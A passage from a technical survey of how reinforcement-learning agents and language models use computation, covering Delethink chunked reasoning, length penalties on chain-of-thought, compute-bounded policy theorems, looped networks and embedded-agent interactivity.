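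*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) introduces Delethink, a method that limits the size of the state instead of the number of thoughts. Delethink divides the reasoning into chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, it deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 or so tokens. The model then writes about 4,000 more to complete the next chunk, so five chunks allow about 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

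The model can no longer access its earlier work, so anything it will need later has to be in the part that remains. Training teaches it to put that information there. The rewards and available tokens stay the same, and only the rule for the next thought state changes. Hanna and Corrado treat that rule as given.

If a chunk has $n$ tokens and the model thinks for $nS$ tokens, the work is proportional to

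$$n^2S^2 \ \text{ with a growing state}, \qquad n^2S \ \text{ with chunks.}$$

With Delethink, thinking 12 times as long takes 12 times the computation instead of 144 times. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to think for around 95,000 tokens on average would take 7 months on one H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months without it. At 24,000 tokens the advantage is small, with a training step taking 215 seconds with Delethink and 249 without it, partly because the model has to reread the retained text at the start of each chunk.

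With the same limit of 24,000 tokens, the model that discarded earlier reasoning did at least as well on competition mathematics as one that kept all of it. It also continued to improve when allowed to reason for over 100,000 tokens, whereas the other model stopped improving near its training length. Halving the chunks to 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Chunks of 2,000 tokens clearly lowered it, though it was still higher than before training.

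The starting policy matters here too. Before any training with Delethink, the model already kept most of its accuracy when the procedure deleted its earlier reasoning, as did much larger models, including one with 120 billion parameters. Aghajohari and colleagues think this at least partly explains why the training works, since a learner needs to produce some successful examples before reward can reinforce them.

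### Penalising long reasoning

Delethink makes each thought cheaper. Many other researchers try to get models to think less by subtracting a penalty for the length of the response. An experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. It trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.005 \times \text{number of tokens}.$$

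On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the average response length fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 after 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The model's average reward on these problems rose during training, from $0.539 - 0.392 = 0.147$ to $0.356 - 0.147 = 0.209$, although the paper concludes that penalising length is not enough. On three of the four collections of problems in the experiment, the same calculation gives a higher score after training than before. With this penalty, a hundred tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least 50 percentage points. On the hardest collection, the model began with an accuracy of 15.3% and an average of 97.3 tokens, for a score of about $-0.33$, so it would have scored higher by writing nothing.

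Hanna and Corrado's assumption that rewards are never negative excludes this problem. With discounting, a wrong answer earns 0 however long the agent has thought. With a penalty, it earns $-0.4$ after 80 tokens but close to 0 if given quickly, so a model that is usually wrong learns to answer quickly. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours discounting for this reason, and adds that no single penalty is likely to suit both easy and hard problems.

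Other penalties have shortened reasoning without this loss. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step of the reasoning increases the model's probability for the correct answer, then puts most of the penalty on the steps that increase it least. The estimated increase is a rough measure of the value of each computation. Responses became 64.3% shorter on average, and accuracy was 5.7% higher than the original model's. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the reinforcement learning rather than the penalty, since the original model had neither.

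Even a crude limit can work. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) cuts off responses that are too long. It reports reductions of over 70% with better accuracy than earlier methods, and attributes previous losses of accuracy to poor training technique rather than the simplicity of the penalty. In the Llama experiment, the reward favoured short wrong answers, which is enough to explain the loss of accuracy. The models also differ in how much they can cut. Large reasoning models often write far more than they need, but a response of 78 tokens probably contains little excess.

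### When thinking remains optimal

An agent in a thought MDP stops thinking once it becomes good enough. In the models of Hay and colleagues and of Kosoy, even the best agent may keep thinking forever. The difference comes from what the agent in each model can know before it thinks.

In a thought MDP, the environment state determines the expected reward of every action, and the policy can depend on that state in any way. The possible policies for the guessing game therefore include one that is always right, and training only has to find it. A thought adds no information about the reward beyond what is in the state.

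An agent that is uncertain about computations can read the same program but treats its output as unknown. For such an agent, the expected reward of an action does depend on the thought state:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s, \tau, a] \ne \mathbb{E}[r \mid s, \tau', a] \quad \text{for some thought states } \tau \text{ and } \tau'.$$

Before the agent thinks, each answer has an expected reward of 0.5. If thoughts are 95% reliable, thinking changes these to 0.95 for one answer and 0.05 for the other. A thought now works like an observation. Thinking first is worth 0.855 and declining is worth 0.6. No third policy earns 1, because the agent does not know any rule for guessing to be right. Thinking is therefore optimal, even though the actions, rewards and discount are the same as before.

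The right model depends on how often the agent meets the same problem. If the game draws its programs from a list of a thousand and always reveals the answer, the agent can eventually memorise the list and stop thinking, as Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts. If each round instead brings a new 50-bit program, one of about $10^{15}$, the agent will almost never see the same program twice, so it will always need to think unless the programs follow a pattern. A fully trained policy still exists in theory, but practice would not produce it. Kosoy's regret bounds for metacognitive agents cover both cases, because they require the agent to learn a pattern only if there is one.

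Hanna and Corrado acknowledge that their agents have no capacity limits. They suggest that thinking may be more useful to an agent with too little capacity to learn every task, because such an agent could use thoughts to adapt the skills it has kept to tasks it has forgotten or never seen.

An uncertain agent still has to judge when a thought is worthwhile, and it can get this wrong. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) tested a planner that incurs a penalty for each step of thinking and estimates how much further thought would change its evaluation of the available actions. In one environment, it did better than the best of several simpler rules at every combination of penalties for thinking and acting. It also needed no tuning, unlike the simpler rules. In another environment, where delay at the start was heavily penalised, it did well in many runs, but its noisy estimates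 of the value of thinking occasionally kept it thinking for so long that it got stuck.

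## Policies with a limited amount of computation

Hanna and Corrado's optimal policy never thinks, because they let a policy be any function of the state, however long it would take to compute. A theorist can exclude policies that take too long to compute by limiting how much computation a policy may use. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues do this in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), first titled *On Computation and Reinforcement Learning*.

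They argue that the standard theory cannot express how the amount of computation affects learning. Neural networks make this effect harder to isolate. An ordinary network passes its input through each layer once, so giving it more computation usually means giving it more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also uses the same amount of computation for every decision, although packing furniture into a truck takes far more thought than placing a robot's right foot.

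### A time limit for policies

Ghugare and colleagues represent a deterministic policy by a Turing machine that reads the state as a string $s$ of 0s and 1s and chooses one of two actions. For a function $t$, the machine is *$t$-bounded* if it always stops within $t(|s|)$ steps, where $|s|$ is the length of $s$. A policy is $t$-bounded if some $t$-bounded machine computes it, and $\Pi_t$ is the class of these policies. With $t(n) = n^2$, for example, a policy can take at most 10,000 steps to respond to a state of 100 bits.

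A policy belongs to the class for a given time limit if some program within that limit computes it, even if the agent runs a slower program that chooses the same actions. These classes resemble the feasible set in bounded optimality, except that the environment does not change while the agent computes, so a policy loses nothing by using all its allowed time.

The main result is the *policy hierarchy theorem*. Suppose that $g$ grows sufficiently more slowly than $t$:

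$$g(n) \in o\!\left(\frac{t(n)}{\log t(n)}\right).$$

Then there is an MDP whose optimal policy runs in time at most proportional to $t(n)$, and where every $g$-bounded policy earns arbitrarily less. For example, some problem can be solved perfectly in about $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$. The theorem assumes that a machine can calculate the limits $g$ and $t$ efficiently, and that every policy has a program shorter than some constant $K_{\max}$.

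The proof uses an adversarial version of the program-guessing game. Each state contains the text of a program $M$, followed by a 1 and a string of 0s. The right action is the opposite of $M$'s output in that state, or a fixed default if $M$ takes too long. A policy with enough time can simulate $M$ and reverse its output. A fast policy fails in states that contain its own program, because the right action there is the opposite of its own output.

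The 0s lengthen the state, which raises the time limit enough for the simulation to finish. Longer programs are slower to simulate, but since none exceeds $K_{\max}$, a single minimum length $n_{\max}$ is enough for all of them.

"Arbitrarily less" is weaker than it sounds. The text is a random string of up to $K_{\max}$ bits, so the proof guarantees a mistake only with probability

$$\frac{1}{2^{K_{\max}+1}-2} .$$

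If $K_{\max}$ were just 100, this would be about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. The average loss can be large only because the theorem places no limit on the penalty for a mistake. With rewards between 0 and 1, as in the standard model, the guaranteed loss would be negligible. The theorem shows that a time limit can matter, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters on ordinary problems.

Ghugare and colleagues present the theorem as a reply to Hanna and Corrado, who attribute the usefulness of thinking to what an agent has learned from earlier tasks. In the theorem, more computation helps even without earlier tasks. The two results are compatible because Hanna and Corrado's policies have no time limit. Ghugare and colleagues add that, under such a limit, an MDP may no longer have an optimal deterministic policy, and an agent that sees the whole state may behave as if part of it were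 hidden.

### Memorising the short problems

A second theorem shows that more computation can reduce overfitting, even though it lets a policy fit more complicated patterns. Under the same assumptions, there is a task in which the best $g$-bounded policy does perfectly in training but fails on infinitely many longer problems, while a policy with more time solves them all.

The states are the same as before. Each correct action now removes a 0 from the end, and the agent earns a reward if it removes the whole string. A wrong action ends the episode without a reward. The number of 0s determines how many steps the problem takes.

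In training, the agent sees only the finitely many states below a certain length, so a fast policy can look up the right actions in a table. On longer problems, the fast policy fails whenever the state contains its own program, while the slower policy continues to simulate and reverse. The proof assumes that the table fits within the limit on program length, which requires either a small training set or a high limit.

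### More computation with the same parameters

To separate computation from parameters in practice, they built a network that applies one small block repeatedly. The block receives the input $x$ and a list of numbers $c_i$, its working memory, which starts at zero. It calculates

$$f_i = \sigma\big(F[x, \tanh c_i]\big), \qquad I_i = \tanh\big(G[x, \tanh c_i]\big),$$

$$c_{i+1} = f_i \odot c_i + (1-f_i) \odot I_i .$$

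$F$ and $G$ are learned linear layers, $\sigma$ maps numbers to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of the memory moves part of the way towards a new value. If $f_i$ is 0.75, the old entry is 0.4 and the proposed one is 0.8, the result is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. The block is called an *interpolation recurrent unit* (IRU) because the new memory is a weighted average of the old and proposed ones. After $N$ repetitions, a final layer turns the memory into an action. The designer can increase $N$ without adding parameters, but the policy uses all $N$ steps in every state.

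The experiments cover 31 tasks. In Boxpick, an agent on a six-by-six grid picks up boxes and carries them to targets. In Lights Out, pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, and the agent has to produce a given pattern. The other 25 tasks come from OGBench, a collection in which agents learn from recorded data to navigate or control a robot arm.

Ghugare and colleagues compared the IRU with two ordinary networks under the same learning algorithm. The MLP, a plain feedforward network, has about as many parameters as the IRU but does less computation. The ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts between layers, does at least as much computation but has about five times as many parameters. In Boxpick, for example, the IRU has 500,000 parameters and the ResNet 3 million. They used standard settings throughout, except that they tuned the ResNet's learning rate separately for Boxpick. The table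 gives success rates on the training tasks in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Task | IRU, 10 steps | ResNet | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, 3 boxes to a neighbouring quarter | 99.7 | 99.7 | 60.5 |
| Boxpick, 4 boxes to a neighbouring quarter | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Boxpick, 1 of 4 boxes out of place | 95.0 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
| Boxpick, 2 of 4 boxes out of place | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
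| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

On the hardest tasks, going from one step to ten raised the success rate up to tenfold. The IRU also learned faster than the ResNet. After a tenth of the training on four boxes, the IRU succeeded 88.0% of the time and the ResNet 45.7%.

To test the second theorem, they also gave the agents longer problems than any in training, such as moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter of the grid. The IRU outperformed the MLP on all of these tasks and the ResNet on most.

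Extra computation didn't always help. Performance often peaked at five steps in most of the grid tasks and puzzles, and it improved only slightly with more steps in the OGBench navigation tasks. More steps also brought no comparable gain when the repeated block was a residual one like those in the ResNet. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, did slightly better than the IRU but took twice as long.

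The gains probably don't come from the mechanism in the theorems. A 3×3 board has only 512 patterns of switches to flip, and a small feedforward network could represent the solution to each. The MLP succeeded only 0.5% of the time, so it evidently failed to learn a policy that it had enough computation to carry out. The ResNet used at least as much computation as the IRU, so a lack of computation alone can't explain its failure on the larger board either.

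In another experiment, Ghugare and colleagues tested how much computation helps an agent to explore and how much it helps the agent to learn from its data. They trained a passive agent on the experience of an active one. When the active agent used one step and the passive agent used five, the passive agent did far better than the active one. When the active agent used five steps and the passive agent used one, the passive agent did worse than a one-step agent that gathered its own experience. More computation therefore helped mainly by letting the agent learn more from its data, and only a little by improving exploration.

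They also measured what computation is worth at different moments. Let $v_5$ be the value of a policy with five steps. The value of its extra computation over the next $n$ moves is the loss from letting a one-step policy $\pi_1$ make those moves:

$$\mathrm{VoC}_n(s_0) = v_5(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{n} v_5(s_n)\Big),$$

where $r_k$ are the rewards that $\pi_1$ earns and $s_n$ is the state it reaches. In Boxpick this value peaked in the first half of an episode, when a bad move is hard to repair, and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places. The policy nevertheless used five steps throughout.

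### Stopping when the answer settles

*Looped Actor* builds on this work with a policy that can stop early. It begins with a theorem about a family of one-move problems whose states have $n+1$ bits. A program that adapts its running time to the state can solve them perfectly in at most $cn+1$ steps on average, for some constant $c$. Any perfect program of limited length that takes equally long in every state needs more than $n^2$ steps. The adaptive program is therefore faster by a factor of at least

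$$\frac{n^2}{cn+1},$$

or about 100 if $c = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The reason is that hard states are rare in these problems, but a program with a fixed running time has to spend as long on every easy state as on the hardest one.

The paper's network repeats a block of a transformer, the design behind most language models, up to 16 times. After each loop $\ell$ it has a probability distribution $p_\ell$ over actions, and it stops as soon as another loop barely changes it:

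$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\ell-1} \,\|\, p_\ell) < \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

On Boxoban, a collection of Sokoban puzzles, this network solved about twice as many levels as one with 16 separate blocks and so 16 times as many parameters. Versions that always ran 4 or 8 loops did much worse. A version that always ran 16 did equally well, but the adaptive network stopped before the sixteenth loop more than 95% of the time and ran over 60% faster. In the puzzles it solved, it used about 6 loops when one push remained and over 10 when 19 remained, but the number of loops had no clear relation to difficulty in the puzzles it failed to solve.

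Across 20 robot-arm tasks, the looped network's advantage over the larger network nearly disappeared, with average success rates of 69.7% and 68.5% respectively. A network that used the block only once averaged 33.0%, but it nearly matched the looped network on one group of these tasks, a button puzzle, with 89.9% against 91.4%.

The stopping rule responds to changes in the policy, which may have little to do with the value of another loop. The network may needlessly keep switching between two equally good moves. It could also stop too early, as an agent that makes the single-step assumption can.

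### An agent inside a larger computation

A time limit on an agent's computation is arbitrary if a theorist sets it by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent's place in the world. The *big world hypothesis* is that the world is always too large for an agent to learn a fixed optimal solution, so the agent should keep adapting. Earlier researchers modelled this by restricting the agent's memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues consider these restrictions ad hoc and object that they limit the benefit of building larger agents.

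Their world is a *universal-local environment*. It is universal because its dynamics can carry out any algorithm, and local because the same rule updates every location from a finite neighbourhood. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell's next state depends on the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours, and its state two steps ahead depends on the five-by-five block of cells centred on it.

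An agent is an automaton that the world simulates in a finite region. At each step it receives an input $x_t$, produces an output $y_t$ and updates its internal state $\theta$:

$$y_t = \pi(x_t;\theta_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_t = u(x_t;\theta_{t-1}).$$

Unlike Orseau and Ring, Lewandowski and colleagues keep a clear exchange of actions and percepts. This requires the agent's input to include everything outside the agent that can affect its internal state over the next $k$ steps of the world, where $k$ is the number of steps the world takes to simulate one step of the agent.

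The proof then mostly consists of matching definitions. The internal state and the input together determine the next internal state and the output, so the agent is a policy with memory. The rest of the world follows its own rule, but the agent sees only its input. It therefore faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, an MDP whose full state is hidden from the agent. Each state of this process is a finite pattern on an infinite grid, so there are countably many states, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

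The agent has only finitely many states. An agent that stores its internal state in 20 cells of the Game of Life has at most $2^{20}$ states, or about a million. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within that many steps. Adding cells raises this limit, but the world will still be larger than the agent. The agent also needs some minimum amount of space, and it may run more slowly than its surroundings, since the world can take several steps to simulate one of the agent's steps.

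### Interactivity

An agent in such a world needs an objective, and Lewandowski and colleagues propose one that doesn't require an outside reward. Let $b$ be the agent's behaviour, the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Its *interactivity* over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that prints the future behaviour when given the past. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero, because its future is simple anyway. An agent that flips coins also scores about zero, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires complex behaviour that follows from what came before.

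Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity grows with the agent's capacity $C$:

$$\alpha C - O(1) < \max \mathbb{I}_T \le C + O(1), \qquad \alpha < 1 .$$

For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store the past and the rest to search for the best possible future. Their argument for the upper bound is that interactivity can't exceed the complexity of the behaviour, which they say can't exceed the capacity of the automaton that generates it. But the behaviour includes inputs, and a large world can supply inputs far more complex than the agent. The argument is sound for an agent that generates all its own inputs, but needs repair for other agents.

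They also propose, in what they call a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting. This is doubtful, because a machine that stores 1,000 random bits and plays them in a loop would score nearly 1,000 without learning anything. Its next 1,000 bits take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but almost none given the past.

The version of interactivity that they use in practice avoids this problem. Description complexity is uncomputable, so they replace it with the errors of a predictor that the agent trains on its own behaviour. If $\delta_{t+k}(\theta)$ is the prediction error at step $t+k$ with parameters $\theta$, then

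$$\hat{\mathbb{I}}_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\delta^2_{t+k}(\theta_{t-1}) - \delta^2_{t+k}(\theta_{t+k-1})\big).$$

The first term uses a frozen copy of the predictor, and the second uses a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's squared errors total 10 and the learning copy's total 3, the score is 7. Once the predictor has learned a loop of bits, both copies predict it equally well and the score falls to zero.

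An agent that stops learning is suboptimal under this objective. If the predictor stops changing, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn the policy's behaviour completely. This result follows from an objective that rewards learning directly, so it doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess, must keep learning forever.

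In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and looked ten steps ahead. A policy built from several linear layers sustained its interactivity by producing waves that gradually changed shape. Adding layers increased the score a lot, while widening them increased it slightly. A policy with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and make a network nonlinear, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern.

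Lewandowski and colleagues caution that their training method, which differentiates through the predictor's learning, can be unstable in deep networks, and that this may explain part of the difference. The networks had at most four layers. The predictor was always linear, which probably made a linear policy easier to predict.

### What a limit cannot express

These approaches place the limit differently:

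| | What is fixed | Who decides how much to compute | Where the limit lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghugare and colleagues | A time budget for each state | The designer | In the class of allowed policies |
| *Looped Actor* | A maximum number of loops | A stopping rule, up to the maximum | In the policy's network |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | The world and its rules | Nobody explicitly, since the world runs the agent | In the agent's surroundings |

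None of them determines when one more step of computation is worth its cost. Suppose an agent in the guessing game has a budget of 1,000 steps per program and no discounting. It runs a program of 1,000 steps and earns 1, but declines a program of 1,001 steps and earns 0.6. This budget is equivalent to a cost of zero for each of the first 1,000 steps and an infinite cost for the next. If each step really costs 0.001, say for electricity, then running a program of 900 steps costs 0.9 and earns only 0.4 more than declining. The agent still runs it, because the program fits within the budget and the cost of each step isn't counted.

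The embedded agent's computation takes time in the world, so delay can have consequences. But interactivity contains no term for these consequences, and the theory has no way to compare a quick answer with a better, later one.

In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed agents playing Atari games how much computation they were using and let them control when to use it. With the same amount of computation for training, these agents did better than ordinary ones on 75% of the games and used a third as much computation on average.

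A limit shared across many decisions can also act somewhat like a penalty on each step, because using a step on one program means giving up whatever the agent could have gained by using it on another. Suppose an agent faces ten programs that take 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000 steps, and knows how long each one takes. With a limit of 100 steps per program, it can run only the shortest. With a shared limit of 1,000 steps, it does best to run the four shortest, which use exactly 1,000 steps and gain $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ over declining. An agent with no limit but a penalty of 0.0009 per step would choose the same four, because each program gains 0.4 before the penalty, which is 0.36 for the fourth program and 0.45 for the fifth.
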